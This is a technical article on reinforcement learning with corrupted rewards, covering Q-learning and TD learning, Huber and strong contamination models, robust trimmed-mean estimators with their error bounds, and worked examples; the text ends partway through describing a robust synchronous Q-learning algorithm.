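# Reinforcement learning from partly corrupted data: when robustness costs only an additive term

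## What does it mean to match the clean-data rate when some rewards are corrupted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its decisions by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new situation. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over many rounds. Most mathematical results assume that the rewards are genuine, meaning that any noise in them comes from the environment. Real data often violate this assumption because sensors fail, fake users distort recommendation systems, people who rate a system's answers can be careless or malicious, and an attacker may change the rewards on purpose.

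Corruption-robust reinforcement learning studies what a learner can still achieve when a small fraction of its data is false and it doesn't know which part. On clean data, the error of a good method shrinks at a known speed, called the clean-data rate. For Q-learning, a standard method, the error shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it. For several problems, researchers have proved that a modified method matches the clean-data rate on corrupted data, apart from an added error that depends on the corrupted fraction. Without such a modification, a few false rewards can ruin the method's answer.

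### The Markov decision process and its optimal values

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each state s and action a, it specifies a mean reward R(s,a) and a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to each next state s′. "Markov" means that these quantities depend only on the current state and action. The learner knows neither R nor P. When it takes action a in state s, it sees a random reward r with mean R(s,a), and then the next state.

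A reward k steps ahead has weight γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the effective length of the future. This is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. Powers of 1/(1−γ) appear in nearly every error bound in the field.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal state-action value function, Q*, gives the expected discounted sum of rewards if the learner takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A learner that knows Q* has an optimal policy, which is to take the action with the largest value in each state. Researchers therefore often measure the error of an estimate Q by ‖Q − Q*‖∞, the largest absolute difference between Q and Q* over all state-action pairs.

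*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the central tool for finding Q* to Richard Bellman's work of 1952. The Bellman optimality operator 𝒯 turns any table of values Q into a new table:

(𝒯Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ],

where the expectation E runs over the next state s′. The new value of a pair is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next, with the old table supplying that later value. Q* is the only table that 𝒯 leaves unchanged.

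The operator also brings any two tables closer together. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the property, γ-contraction, as

‖𝒯Q₁ − 𝒯Q₂‖∞ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞.

This is because the reward R(s,a) cancels when we subtract one output from the other. The difference is then γ times an average of differences between two maxima, none of which can exceed the largest gap between the tables. Someone who knows R and P can therefore start from any table and converge to Q* exponentially fast by applying 𝒯 repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications shrink the error about a hundredfold.

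The same inequality bounds the effect of errors in the rewards. If the learner uses mean rewards that are off by at most b at every state-action pair and solves the resulting equation exactly, its answer differs from Q* by at most b/(1−γ). The reward error contributes at most b at the current step, γb at the next, γ²b at the one after that, and so on, which sums to b/(1−γ). In a process with one state and one action, Q* = R/(1−γ), so an error of b in the reward changes the answer by exactly b/(1−γ).

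### Q-learning and temporal-difference learning

Without R and P, nobody can compute 𝒯. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan analysed in 1992, replaces it with a single observation. After seeing reward r and next state s′ at the pair (s,a), the learner sets

Q_new(s,a) = (1 − α) · Q_old(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q_old(s′,a′) ],

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as an exponential moving average between the current estimate and a noisy target. The target contains the learner's own estimate of later values, a device known as bootstrapping. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable pace (their sum is infinite, the sum of their squares finite) and the learner keeps visiting every pair, the table converges to Q* with probability one. This standard algorithm, with no protection against false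 data, is vanilla Q-learning.

Theorists study reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards under two sampling schemes. In synchronous sampling, a simulator supplies a fresh reward and next state for every state-action pair at each iteration, and the learner updates its value estimates for all pairs at once. In asynchronous sampling, the learner follows one trajectory and sees one pair at a time. A robot or a trading program normally has only the trajectory, so synchronous updating is impractical in the typical setting, according to *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The iteration count T also represents different amounts of data under the two schemes, because a synchronous iteration uses one sample for every state-action pair, while an asynchronous step uses one sample in total.

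The asynchronous regime adds two quantities, the minimum visitation probability λ_min and the mixing time τ. λ_min is the long-run share of time that the learner spends on the least visited state-action pair. An asynchronous update still contracts on average, but by a factor of 1 − (1−γ)λ_min instead of γ. With γ = 0.9 and λ_min = 0.01, that factor is 0.999 instead of 0.9. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of the current state barely depends on the starting state. Consecutive samples are correlated, so when the mixing time is long, T samples carry less information than T independent ones. Many proofs first treat each state as an independent draw from the long-run distribution, then account for the correlation.

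Temporal-difference learning (TD) solves a smaller problem. Here the policy is already there, and the learner only estimates how good it is: the value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under that policy. When there are too many states for a table, the learner describes each state by a short list of numbers, the feature vector φ(s), and approximates V(s) by the inner product ⟨φ(s), θ⟩ with a weight vector θ. The simplest version, TD(0), dates from Richard Sutton's work of 1988. Its update is

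θ_new = θ_old + α · [ r + γ⟨φ(s′), θ_old⟩ − ⟨φ(s), θ_old⟩ ] · φ(s).

The term in square brackets is the difference between the prediction made after one more step and the prediction made before it. On clean data, vanilla TD converges to a weight vector θ*, which reproduces V exactly when every state has its own feature and approximates it otherwise. The update contains no maximum, so everything is linear in the rewards, which makes an attack on TD particularly easy to analyse.

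### Three models of corruption

Most of the results on corrupted Q-learning and TD come from Sreejeet Maity and Aritra Mitra, who have used two models from robust statistics. The milder one is Huber contamination. Each reward is corrupted with probability ε, independently of everything else, and the learner then sees a number drawn from a distribution chosen by an adversary instead of the genuine reward. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) allows that distribution to vary with time, the state-action pair and the whole history, and allows the false rewards to be arbitrarily large. The adversary may therefore know the environment completely, but it can't choose which steps are corrupted. The learner isn't told which rewards are false, but because ε is below 1/2, most samples are genuine on average.

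Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, also allow corrupted states. A second coin flip decides whether the learner sees the true next state or one the adversary picked. The two flips may be correlated, so false rewards and false states may arrive together.

Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the data before choosing what to corrupt. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) gives it complete knowledge of the MDP and of everything the learner observes, and lets it rewrite the rewards of any iterations it likes. The only limit is that, for every t, it may corrupt at most a fraction ε of the first t iterations. With ε = 0.01, the adversary cannot corrupt any of the first 99 iterations, and it can corrupt at most 100 of the first 10,000. Under Huber contamination, the number of corrupted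 iterations in the first 10,000 is random, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10.

Which samples are corrupted matters more than how many. Huber's model selects samples at random, regardless of their values, so the genuine samples that survive still represent the true distribution. A strong adversary can replace exactly the hundred highest genuine rewards, which distorts the remaining data as well. Maity and Mitra (2024) show that vanilla Q-learning fails even against the weaker Huber adversary, while their robust algorithm withstands even the strong one.

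Work on online learning, where the learner explores and loses reward when it makes mistakes, usually counts corruption differently. The interaction is divided into episodes of fixed length, all of which would come from a "nominal" MDP if there were no corruption. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and colleagues, 2019) and *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) both use this set-up. In the second paper, a process with other rewards and transitions can replace the nominal MDP in episode t. A number c_t measures how much the two processes differ, and the corruption budget C is the sum of the c_t over all episodes.

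The corruption c_t can be measured in more than one way. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare the Bellman operators of the clean and corrupted processes, which puts false rewards and false transitions on one scale. For simplicity, they assume that the corruption in any single round is bounded. Ye, Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, require only a bound on the total, so most of the corruption may occur in a few rounds. The learner does not see which episodes are corrupted, and a guarantee in this model must hold for every sequence of corruptions within the budget, however well the adversary knows the nominal process.

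The average corruption C/T corresponds only loosely to ε, because the budget C limits the total size of the changes, while Huber and strong contamination limit only the number of false samples. With C = 100 and 10,000 episodes, the adversary can shift the rewards of a hundred episodes by 1 each or of all 10,000 by 0.01 each. Under Huber or strong contamination, each false reward can be arbitrarily large.

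### The form of the guarantee

The guarantee under study has two terms:

error after T samples ≤ (clean-data rate) + f(ε).

The synchronous algorithm of Maity and Mitra (2024) is a concrete case. If ε is below 1/16, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ chosen in advance,

‖Q_T − Q*‖∞ ≤ d₀/T + Õ( r̄ / ((1−γ)^(5/2) · √T) ) + O( r̄√ε / (1−γ) ).

Here d₀ is the error of the initial table and r̄ ≥ 1 is a bound on the size of genuine rewards. The symbol O hides constant factors, and Õ hides logarithms as well. The first two terms go to zero as data accumulate. In its dependence on T and on 1/(1−γ), the middle one matches bounds that earlier researchers had proved for vanilla Q-learning on clean data. The last is the additive corruption term. (The paper's abstract gives it as O(ε), but the theorem has √ε.)

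For asynchronous data, Maity and Mitra obtain a bound of the same form, with powers of 1/λ_min in both terms. In TD learning, the bound is usually on the squared error and is τ/T plus a multiple of ε, up to logarithms and other constants. Taking square roots gives 1/√T and √ε, as before.

Matching the clean-data rate means that the error terms that shrink with more data do so about as fast as they would without corruption. It does not mean that the estimate converges to Q*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the middle term equals the last when T = 1/((1−γ)³ε), which is 100,000 iterations for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Until roughly that point, the learner improves about as fast as it would on clean data; well beyond it, extra data barely reduce the error. The remaining error is not always negligible. Entries of Q* can be as large as r̄/(1−γ), and the corruption term is a constant times √ε of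 that maximum. If one reward in a hundred is corrupted, the resulting error may be on the order of a tenth of the maximum.

A learner that could recognise and discard false samples would have a multiplicative penalty instead of an additive one. It would keep a share 1 − ε of its data, so its error would rise by a factor of 1/√(1−ε), or about half a per cent for ε = 0.01. This error would still vanish with more data. For large T, an additive term is therefore worse than a constant factor, and the phrase "only an additive term" can be misleading.

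The comparison reverses when the factor contains the corruption budget, C. If an adversary corrupts a constant fraction ε of T rounds, then C = εT. A bound of C·√T on total loss becomes ε√T per round, which grows without limit and so guarantees nothing. A bound of √T + C gives 1/√T + ε per round from the same data. The difference between a product and a sum therefore matters a great deal for regret, the measure of performance in online exploration.

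The function f must also not depend on the size of the false rewards. A bound such as ε times the largest false reward is additive, but an adversary that can insert any reward can make the bound arbitrarily large. The bounds of Maity and Mitra contain ε, the discount factor and the spread of the genuine rewards, but no other property of the attack.

If genuine rewards had a known range, the learner could limit much of the damage by clipping every observation to that range. Much of the theory rules this out by assuming only that rewards have finite variance, which allows heavy tails. Genuine extreme values then occur, so a single large reward could be either corrupted or genuine. If a state-action pair instead gives exactly the same reward on every clean visit, the penalty disappears. Maity and Mitra point out that once the learner has visited each pair often enough, most of the pair's samples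 are genuine and identical, so the median recovers R(s,a) exactly.

### How a few false rewards mislead vanilla Q-learning

Vanilla Q-learning has no f(ε) that is independent of the attack. The proof by Maity and Mitra (2024) uses a Huber adversary who attaches a fixed distribution of false rewards to each pair. Write F(s,a) for the mean of that distribution. The observed reward at (s,a) then has mean

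R̃(s,a) = (1−ε) · R(s,a) + ε · F(s,a).

Only the rewards have changed; the transitions are genuine, and samples from different iterations are still independent. The data is therefore equivalent to ordinary data from an MDP that differs from the real one only in its reward function. By the classical convergence theorem, the table converges with probability one to Q̃, the fixed point of a perturbed Bellman operator with R̃ in place of R. Collecting more samples doesn't correct this error, because it only brings the table closer to Q̃.

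How far Q̃ lies from Q* depends on the adversary. Maity and Mitra build an example with five states and two actions, L and R. In state 1, L gives a reward of d and R gives −d, where d is positive. L leads to state 2 with probability p and otherwise to state 5. R leads to state 3 with probability p and otherwise to an end state with no reward. States 2 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step for either action, and at each step the learner moves with probability 1 − p to state 4 or 5, where the reward is 0 forever. By symmetry, what follows the first step has the same value for both actions, β = γp/(1−γp). So Q*(1,L) = d + β and Q*(1,R) = −d + β, and L is the better action by 2d.

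The adversary interferes only in state 1. With probability ε it reports −C in place of the reward for L, and +C in place of the reward for R, where

C = ((2−ε)d + κ)/ε

and κ is any positive number. (This C is the size of a false reward, not a corruption budget.) Take d = 1, ε = 0.01 and κ = 1. Then C = (1.99 + 1)/0.01 = 299. The mean observed reward for L becomes 0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 299 = −2, and for R it becomes +2.

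| Action in state 1 | True mean reward | Mean observed reward | Entry of Q* | Limit of vanilla Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | −2 | 1 + β | −2 + β |
| R | −1 | 2 | −1 + β | 2 + β |

Both entries are off by 3, and their ranking is reversed. In general, each entry is off by 2d + κ. A learner that acts on its table chooses R, receives −1 when it could have received 1, and estimates the value of the decision as 2 + β. The error can be arbitrarily large because κ has no upper limit.

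For any attack of this shape, the error is ε(d + C), which grows linearly with the false reward. With d = 1 and ε = 0.01, any false reward above 99 reverses the ranking. Even if the adversary corrupts only one sample in a thousand, a false reward of 2,999 produces the same error of 3.

The error in the example stays in state 1 because no other state leads there. In most environments, it would spread. If we add a state that always leads to state 1 and gives no reward, its true value is γ(1 + β), but the corrupted table gives γ(2 + β), even though every reward observed in the new state is genuine. Maity and Mitra warn that bias can accumulate over time through bootstrapping in this way, and that false next states can contribute to it. In a state that always returns to itself, a reward error of 3 becomes a value error of 3/(1−γ), or 30 when γ = 0.9.

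The clean rewards in the five-state example contain no noise, so a learner that took the median of its observations for each state-action pair would eventually find the true rewards. The data therefore contain enough information, and the method fails because one very large number can badly distort a running average.

### Moving the TD solution to any point

In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) consider TD under any fixed policy whose trajectory keeps returning to every state without falling into a regular cycle, so they don't need to construct a special environment. They remove the noise from genuine rewards to isolate the effect of the attack. In state s, the learner sees the true mean reward with probability 1 − ε and a fixed false number C(s) with probability ε.

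On clean data the limit of TD has a closed form. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, D the diagonal matrix of long-run state frequencies, P the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, I the identity matrix and R the vector of mean rewards. With A = Φᵀ D (γP − I) Φ, the limit is

θ* = −A⁻¹ Φᵀ D R.

The rewards enter only through R, and they enter linearly. Replacing R with the mixture (1−ε)R + εC therefore gives a mixture of solutions:

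θ̃ = (1−ε) θ* + ε · ( −A⁻¹ Φᵀ D C ).

The first part is the true solution, slightly shrunk. The second is a vector that the adversary controls through C. For any target w, the adversary can solve this equation for false rewards that make θ̃ equal to w. These rewards contain a factor of 1/ε, so they must be larger when corruption is rarer, but they exist for every positive ε.

Suppose a problem has a single state, the true reward is always 1, and γ = 0.9, so the true value is 10. An adversary who can corrupt one sample in a thousand can make the learner settle on 0 by inserting a reward of −999, because the average reward is then 0.999 · 1 − 0.001 · 999 = 0. A reward of −1,999 would make it settle on −10.

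Tabular Q-learning is just as vulnerable if the adversary can falsify rewards at every state-action pair. The adversary can choose any target table q and set the mean observed reward at (s,a) to q(s,a) − γ · E[max over a′ of q(s′,a′)]. Then q is the only solution to the perturbed Bellman equation, so vanilla Q-learning converges to q.

The formula for θ̃ also shows why "O(ε)" alone doesn't adequately describe robustness. Vanilla TD has a corruption term proportional to ε, but the factor in front of ε contains C, which the adversary sets. Maity and Mitra compare this with their own algorithm, Robust-TD, which replaces the plain average of rewards with a robust estimate of the mean. The factor in front of ε in its error bound depends on the variance of the genuine rewards, their mean size and the features, and it stays the same however large the false rewards become.

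## How accurately can an average be estimated from corrupted samples?

Maity and Mitra's robust algorithms replace the running average of rewards with an estimate that a few false values cannot move far. Statisticians studied such estimates long before anyone used them in reinforcement learning, and their results limit what a learner can achieve. Maity and Mitra point out that learning Q* in an MDP with one state and one action amounts to estimating the mean reward from noisy observations, some of which are false. An algorithm that works for all MDPs therefore cannot do better than the best estimator of a mean.

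Suppose a learner has M independent samples of a reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Rewards along a single trajectory are correlated, so the work on TD uses a related estimator, the median of means.) An adversary has falsified up to a fraction ε of the samples. The learner wants an estimate close to μ with probability at least 1 − δ.

### The average and the median

Even on clean data, the ordinary average is a poor choice if the learner can assume only a finite variance, because genuine extreme values distort it too often. Lugosi and Mendelson (2021) note in *Robust multivariate mean estimation* that the best error the average can guarantee is of order σ/√(δM), while better estimators achieve σ√(log(2/δ)/M). For a failure probability δ of one in a million, the factor multiplying σ/√M is 1,000 for the average and about 4 for the better estimators. Reinforcement learning needs δ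 this small because the estimate must be accurate for every state-action pair at every iteration, and the chances of failure add up.

The median resists false values, but it can be far from the mean when rewards are skewed. If a reward is 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, its mean is 4 and its median is 0.

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the ordinary average and the median. In its classical form, it discards the k smallest and the k largest samples and averages the rest. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) explains that it is the ordinary average when k = 0 and a median when k is as large as possible. John Tukey proposed it in 1962 for data with outliers.

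### The estimator of Lugosi and Mendelson

Maity and Mitra use a variant by Lugosi and Mendelson. It takes ε and δ as inputs and sets a trimming level

ζ = 8ε + 24 · log(4/δ)/M.

The procedure then has four steps:

1. Split the M samples into a calibration half and an averaging half.
2. Sort the calibration half. Let a be the value at position ζM/2 from the bottom, and b the value at position (1−ζ)M/2.
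3. Clip the averaging half to the interval from a to b, so that anything below a becomes a and anything above b becomes b.
4. Return the average of the clipped values.

Strictly speaking, this is a clipped mean, since no sample in the averaging half drops out. (Maity and Mitra's 2026 paper describes the estimator in its main text as an average of only the samples between the limits, but the algorithm in its appendix clips.)

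We can follow the steps by hand with twenty samples and a trimming level of 0.2, chosen for convenience. Suppose the true mean is 5 and the adversary has falsified one value in each half.

| | Samples |
|---|---|
| Calibration half, sorted | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, **900** |
| Averaging half | 5, 3, 6, 4, 5, 7, 5, 4, 6, **1000** |
| Averaging half after clipping | 5, 4, 6, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 6, **6** |

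The lower limit is the second-smallest calibration value, 4, and the upper limit is the eighth-smallest, 6. The clipped values add up to 51, so the estimate is 5.1, whereas the ordinary average of all twenty samples is 99.5. If the adversary had written a million instead of 1,000, the estimate would still be 5.1, because the false value would still count as 6. One false value in the averaging half can shift the result by at most 0.2, a tenth of the distance between the limits.

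### Why the error is of order √ε

Lugosi and Mendelson prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimate − μ| ≤ cσ · ( √ε + √(log(1/δ)/M) ),

where the constant c depends neither on the distribution of the rewards nor on the attack. The second term is the best possible error on clean data, up to a constant. The first is an additive corruption term.

The proof first shows that the adversary has little influence on the clipping limits. At worst, all the false samples are in the calibration half, where they make up a share of 2ε, which is at most ζ/4 because ζ is at least 8ε. With high probability, b then lies between the value that genuine rewards exceed with probability 2ζ and the value that they exceed with probability ζ/2. The same argument applies to a.

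The finite variance keeps this range close to the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, a value that genuine rewards exceed with probability ζ/2 lies at most σ√(2/ζ) above μ. False samples make up at most a fraction 2ε of the averaging half, and clipping keeps each one within a constant multiple of σ/√ζ of μ. Together they shift the average by at most order εσ/√ζ, and therefore by at most order σ√ε.

Clipping also introduces error by cutting off genuine extreme rewards. These occur with a probability of order ζ, and the finite variance limits their contribution to the mean to order σ√ζ. Since ζ is the sum of a multiple of ε and a multiple of log(4/δ)/M, its square root is at most the sum of the two terms in the bound. The remaining random error is easy to control because the sample is split. The limits a and b come from one half, so the genuine samples in the other half are still independent draws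 once a and b are fixed.

If fewer than about log(2/δ) samples are false, the corruption term is no larger than the random error, so the guarantee has the same order as on clean data. With more false samples, the corruption term dominates.

The proved constants are large. An explicit version of the theorem bounds the error by 10σ√ζ. For ε = 0.01 and unlimited data, ζ is 0.08, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 2.8 standard deviations. This guarantee is of little practical use, and the real error is often far smaller. The theorem is useful for showing how the error depends on ε, σ and M.

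### Two worlds that produce the same data

A learner that can assume only a finite variance cannot avoid the √ε term, whatever estimator it uses. The proof describes two worlds with different mean rewards in which the learner sees exactly the same data. *Sparse Mean Estimation in Adversarial Settings via Incremental Learning* (2023) contains a simple pair:

- In world A, the genuine reward is always 0. With probability ε, the adversary replaces it with σ/√ε.
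- In world B, the genuine reward is σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The adversary does nothing.

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the learner in both worlds sees a reward of 10 about once in a hundred samples and 0 otherwise. The true mean is 0 in world A and 0.01 · 10 = 0.1 in world B. World B satisfies the variance limit, since the mean square of its reward is 0.01 · 100 = 1 and its variance is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99.

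An estimate m is off by |m| in world A and by |m − 0.1| in world B. These two errors add to at least 0.1, so one of them is at least 0.05. Any procedure gives the same distribution of estimates in both worlds, because its input has the same distribution. It is therefore off by 0.05 or more with probability at least one half in at least one of the worlds. For general σ and ε, the unavoidable error is σ√ε/2. More data doesn't reduce this error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often a 10 appears, which is once in a hundred samples in both worlds.

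The estimator of Lugosi and Mendelson returns 0 on these data once the sample is large, because both clipping limits are 0. This estimate is correct in world A and off by 0.1 in world B. Always answering 0.05 would halve the worst-case error, and no method could reduce it further.

The argument also explains why moderate false rewards do the most harm. If the adversary in world A inserted rewards of 1,000 instead of 10, the matching world B would have a standard deviation of about 100. A learner that knows σ is at most 1 could rule out that world and disregard the large values. The false reward σ/√ε is about as large as a genuine reward occurring with frequency ε could be.

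This pair is a special case of a general rule for Huber contamination. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that an adversary can make any two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1−ε). The adversary adds to each distribution the probability mass that only the other has.

Under strong contamination, the adversary can also hide genuine rewards. In Lugosi and Mendelson's lower bound, the adversary picks the value that genuine rewards exceed with probability ε/2 and lowers every sample above it to that value. It can almost always do this without exceeding the number of samples it is allowed to change, and the result looks like clean data from a distribution with a shorter upper tail. Even an adversary with complete freedom can hardly do better than this simple attack, or than leaving the data alone when the random error is already larger, which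 Lugosi and Mendelson call rather surprising.

### How the penalty depends on the genuine rewards

World B contains a genuine reward ten standard deviations from the mean. If the learner can assume that genuine rewards are never that extreme, the adversary must use less extreme false rewards, and the penalty falls.

Oliveira and colleagues make this precise for the classical trimmed mean. For any p ≥ 1, let ν_p be the p-th root of the average of |X − μ|^p, where X is a genuine reward, so that ν₂ = σ. Up to a constant, the corruption term is

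ν_p · ε^(1−1/p)

for whichever p gives the smallest value. With p = 2 this is σ√ε. If the fourth moment is also finite, p = 4 gives ε^(3/4), or about 0.03 for ε = 0.01 and ν₄ = 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) proves a lower bound with the same exponent, so the improvement in ε can't go further under these assumptions.

The formula also covers rewards with infinite variance. If ν_p is finite only up to p = 1.5, the corruption term is of order ε^(1/3), about 0.2 for ε = 0.01. The random error then shrinks like M^(−1/3) instead of M^(−1/2), and no estimator can guarantee a faster rate, even on clean data. Both the 1/√T rate and the √ε penalty therefore require finite variance.

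**Sub-Gaussian rewards.** A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, up to scale. In terms of moments, ν_p is at most a constant times σ√p for every p ≥ 2. Lugosi and Mendelson set p = log(1/ε), which makes the factor ε^(−1/p) equal to the constant e. The resulting term is of order σε√(log(1/ε)), or about 0.02 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. They also show that a strong adversary can force an error of this order for some sub-Gaussian distributions.

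They leave open whether the logarithm disappears under Huber contamination. A variation on the two worlds shows that it remains. In world A, the genuine rewards are standard normal, and the adversary replaces each one with √(log(1/ε)) with probability ε. In world B, that mixture is itself the distribution of genuine rewards. Both genuine distributions are sub-Gaussian with constants that don't depend on ε, and the observed data have the same distribution in both worlds, but the genuine means differ by ε√(log(1/ε)). For ε = 0.01, the inserted value is 2.1, which would be unremarkable in a normal sample.

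If the learner knows that rewards are exactly normal, it can rule out World B, because the mixture isn't normal. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* shows that when the variance is also known, the median has an error of about 1.25σε under Huber contamination, and no estimator has a smaller error. Symmetry is enough to remove the logarithm, because the median and mean of a symmetric distribution coincide. *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (2024) gives a squared error of order ε²σ² for sub-Gaussian noise that is symmetric or has a known distribution, and of order ε² log(1/ε) σ² when the distribution is unknown and may be asymmetric.

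If rewards lie in a known interval of width B, the learner can clip every observation to that interval. Each false sample then moves the ordinary average of M samples by at most B/M, so the penalty is at most about εB. No estimator can guarantee a penalty of smaller order. Suppose the genuine reward is always at the bottom of the interval and the adversary inserts the top value with probability ε. The learner can't distinguish this from a case in which the top value is a genuine reward that occurs with probability ε, and the true means in the two cases differ by εB. The bound of Oliveira and colleagues gives the same order without requiring the learner to know the interval, because ν_p is at most B for every p and ε^(1−1/p) approaches ε as p grows.

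This weakens one claim in the 2024 paper on robust Q-learning. Its main theorem has a corruption term of order r̄√ε/(1−γ) for rewards between −r̄ and r̄, and Maity and Mitra conjecture that such a term is unavoidable because these rewards can have a variance as large as r̄². But with σ = r̄, world B needs an uncorrupted reward of r̄/√ε, which is ten times the permitted maximum when ε = 0.01. Clipping rewards to the known range would keep the error in each mean reward below 2r̄ε under Huber contamination, or 0.02r̄ for the same ε. The √ε term becomes unavoidable only when rewards may have heavy tails, as they may in the paper's extension to unbounded rewards and in the later work on asynchronous data.

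**Deterministic rewards.** The penalty is zero when every clean visit gives the same reward R, because the median equals R as long as most samples are clean. Under strong contamination with ε below 1/2, most samples are always clean. Under Huber contamination, corrupted samples could form a majority by chance, but the probability falls exponentially with the number of visits. With ε = 0.1 and 21 visits, it is less than one in 500,000.

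The estimator of Lugosi and Mendelson also recovers R, because both clipping limits equal R when few enough samples are false. Although the genuine rewards in world A are deterministic, this doesn't contradict the two-world argument, because the estimator errs in world B instead. A learner that knew its rewards were deterministic could rule out world B.

The following table compares the cases, leaving out constants and setting the relevant scale (σ, ν₄ or B) to 1.

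| What holds for genuine rewards | Order of the penalty | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Finite fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Known range | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first and fourth rows widens as corruption becomes rarer, from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100. A trimmed mean has a smaller error when the rewards have lighter tails, even if the learner doesn't know which row applies.

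### How much corruption the estimator allows

No estimator can work when half the samples are corrupted, because the adversary can draw that half from a different distribution and the estimator cannot tell which half is real. The error grows without limit as the corrupted fraction ε approaches 1/2. For σ = 1, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* constructs two distributions whose means differ by √(2ε/(1−2ε)). This difference is 0.14 for ε = 0.01, 2 for ε = 0.4 and 7 for ε = 0.49.

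The estimator of Lugosi and Mendelson stops working at a much lower corruption fraction. The position of its lower limit a must be below that of its upper limit b, which requires ζ < 1/2. Since ζ includes 8ε, the corruption fraction ε must be below 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. Maity and Mitra (2024) state this range for strong contamination.

The other part of ζ requires at least 48 · log(4/δ)/(1−16ε) samples, which is about 340 for ε = δ = 0.01. The theorem, as Maity and Mitra quote it, requires only δ ≥ 4e^(−M/2), which 12 samples satisfy. But with 12 samples, the formula gives a trimming level of about 12, and the positions in step 2 don't exist. The stated condition is therefore too weak for small samples, though this doesn't affect the behaviour for large M.

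Huber contamination needs an adjustment because the number of false samples is random and can exceed εM. In their 2026 paper, Maity and Mitra first raise the fraction to

ε′ = ε + 32 · log(4/δ)/(3M).

Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, shows that the number of false samples exceeds 3ε′M/2 with probability at most δ/2. Running the same estimator with corruption fraction 3ε′/2 and failure probability δ/2 then gives an error bound of the same form, with log(8/δ) in place of log(4/δ) and a larger constant. The constant used in the experiments is about 100, so for ε = 0.01 the corruption term alone is ten standard deviations.

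The adjustment also narrows the range of ε. Substituting the new values into the formula for the trimming level gives

ζ = 12ε + ( 128 · log(4/δ) + 24 · log(8/δ) )/M.

Even with unlimited data, ζ < 1/2 now requires ε < 1/24, or about 4.2 per cent. The paper's problem statement allows any ε below 1/2 and doesn't mention this restriction, but the estimator as described has no valid clipping limits when ε is above 1/24. For ε = δ = 0.01, the minimum sample size rises from about 340 to about 2,440.

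Neither 1/16 nor 1/24 is a fundamental limit. The factor 3/2 is a safety margin for the random number of false samples, and it can be much smaller when the sample is large. Oliveira and colleagues also show that the classical trimmed mean, without any split, achieves the optimal order under strong contamination for every ε below 1/2, provided the sample is large enough, with a constant that depends on how close ε is to 1/2. Their estimator removes k = ⌊εM⌋ + ⌈log(4/δ)⌉ samples from each end. For M = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, it removes 16 samples from each end, while the estimator of Lugosi and Mendelson sets its limits about 22 per cent of the way in from each end.

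The number k must be at least the number of false samples. In the twenty-sample example, k = 2 removes both false values and gives 5.25, but k = 1 leaves the 900 in place and gives 54.8. Maity and Mitra rely only on their estimator's error bound, so the classical trimmed mean could presumably replace the estimator and extend their guarantees to larger corruption fractions.

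## How does robust Q-learning keep the clean-data rate?

The trimmed mean estimates one number from a fixed batch of samples, whereas Q-learning estimates a table of values that depend on one another, from data that arrive step by step. Maity and Mitra solved this problem for synchronous data in 2024 and for a single trajectory in 2026. Their algorithms keep the classical Q-learning update and change only the reward that goes into it. The learner replaces the latest observed reward with a robust average of all the rewards it has seen for that state-action pair, and overrides this average if it is implausibly large.

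### The synchronous algorithm

In each iteration of the 2024 algorithm, the learner does the following for each of the N state-action pairs:

1. It adds the new reward to the pair's history.
2. It computes the trimmed mean of that history, with failure probability δ₁ = δ/(2NT), since all NT trimmed means must be accurate at once.
3. If the trimmed mean exceeds a threshold G_t in absolute value, the learner replaces it with G_t or −G_t, whichever has the same sign.
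4. It updates Q as usual, with the result of step 3 as the reward.

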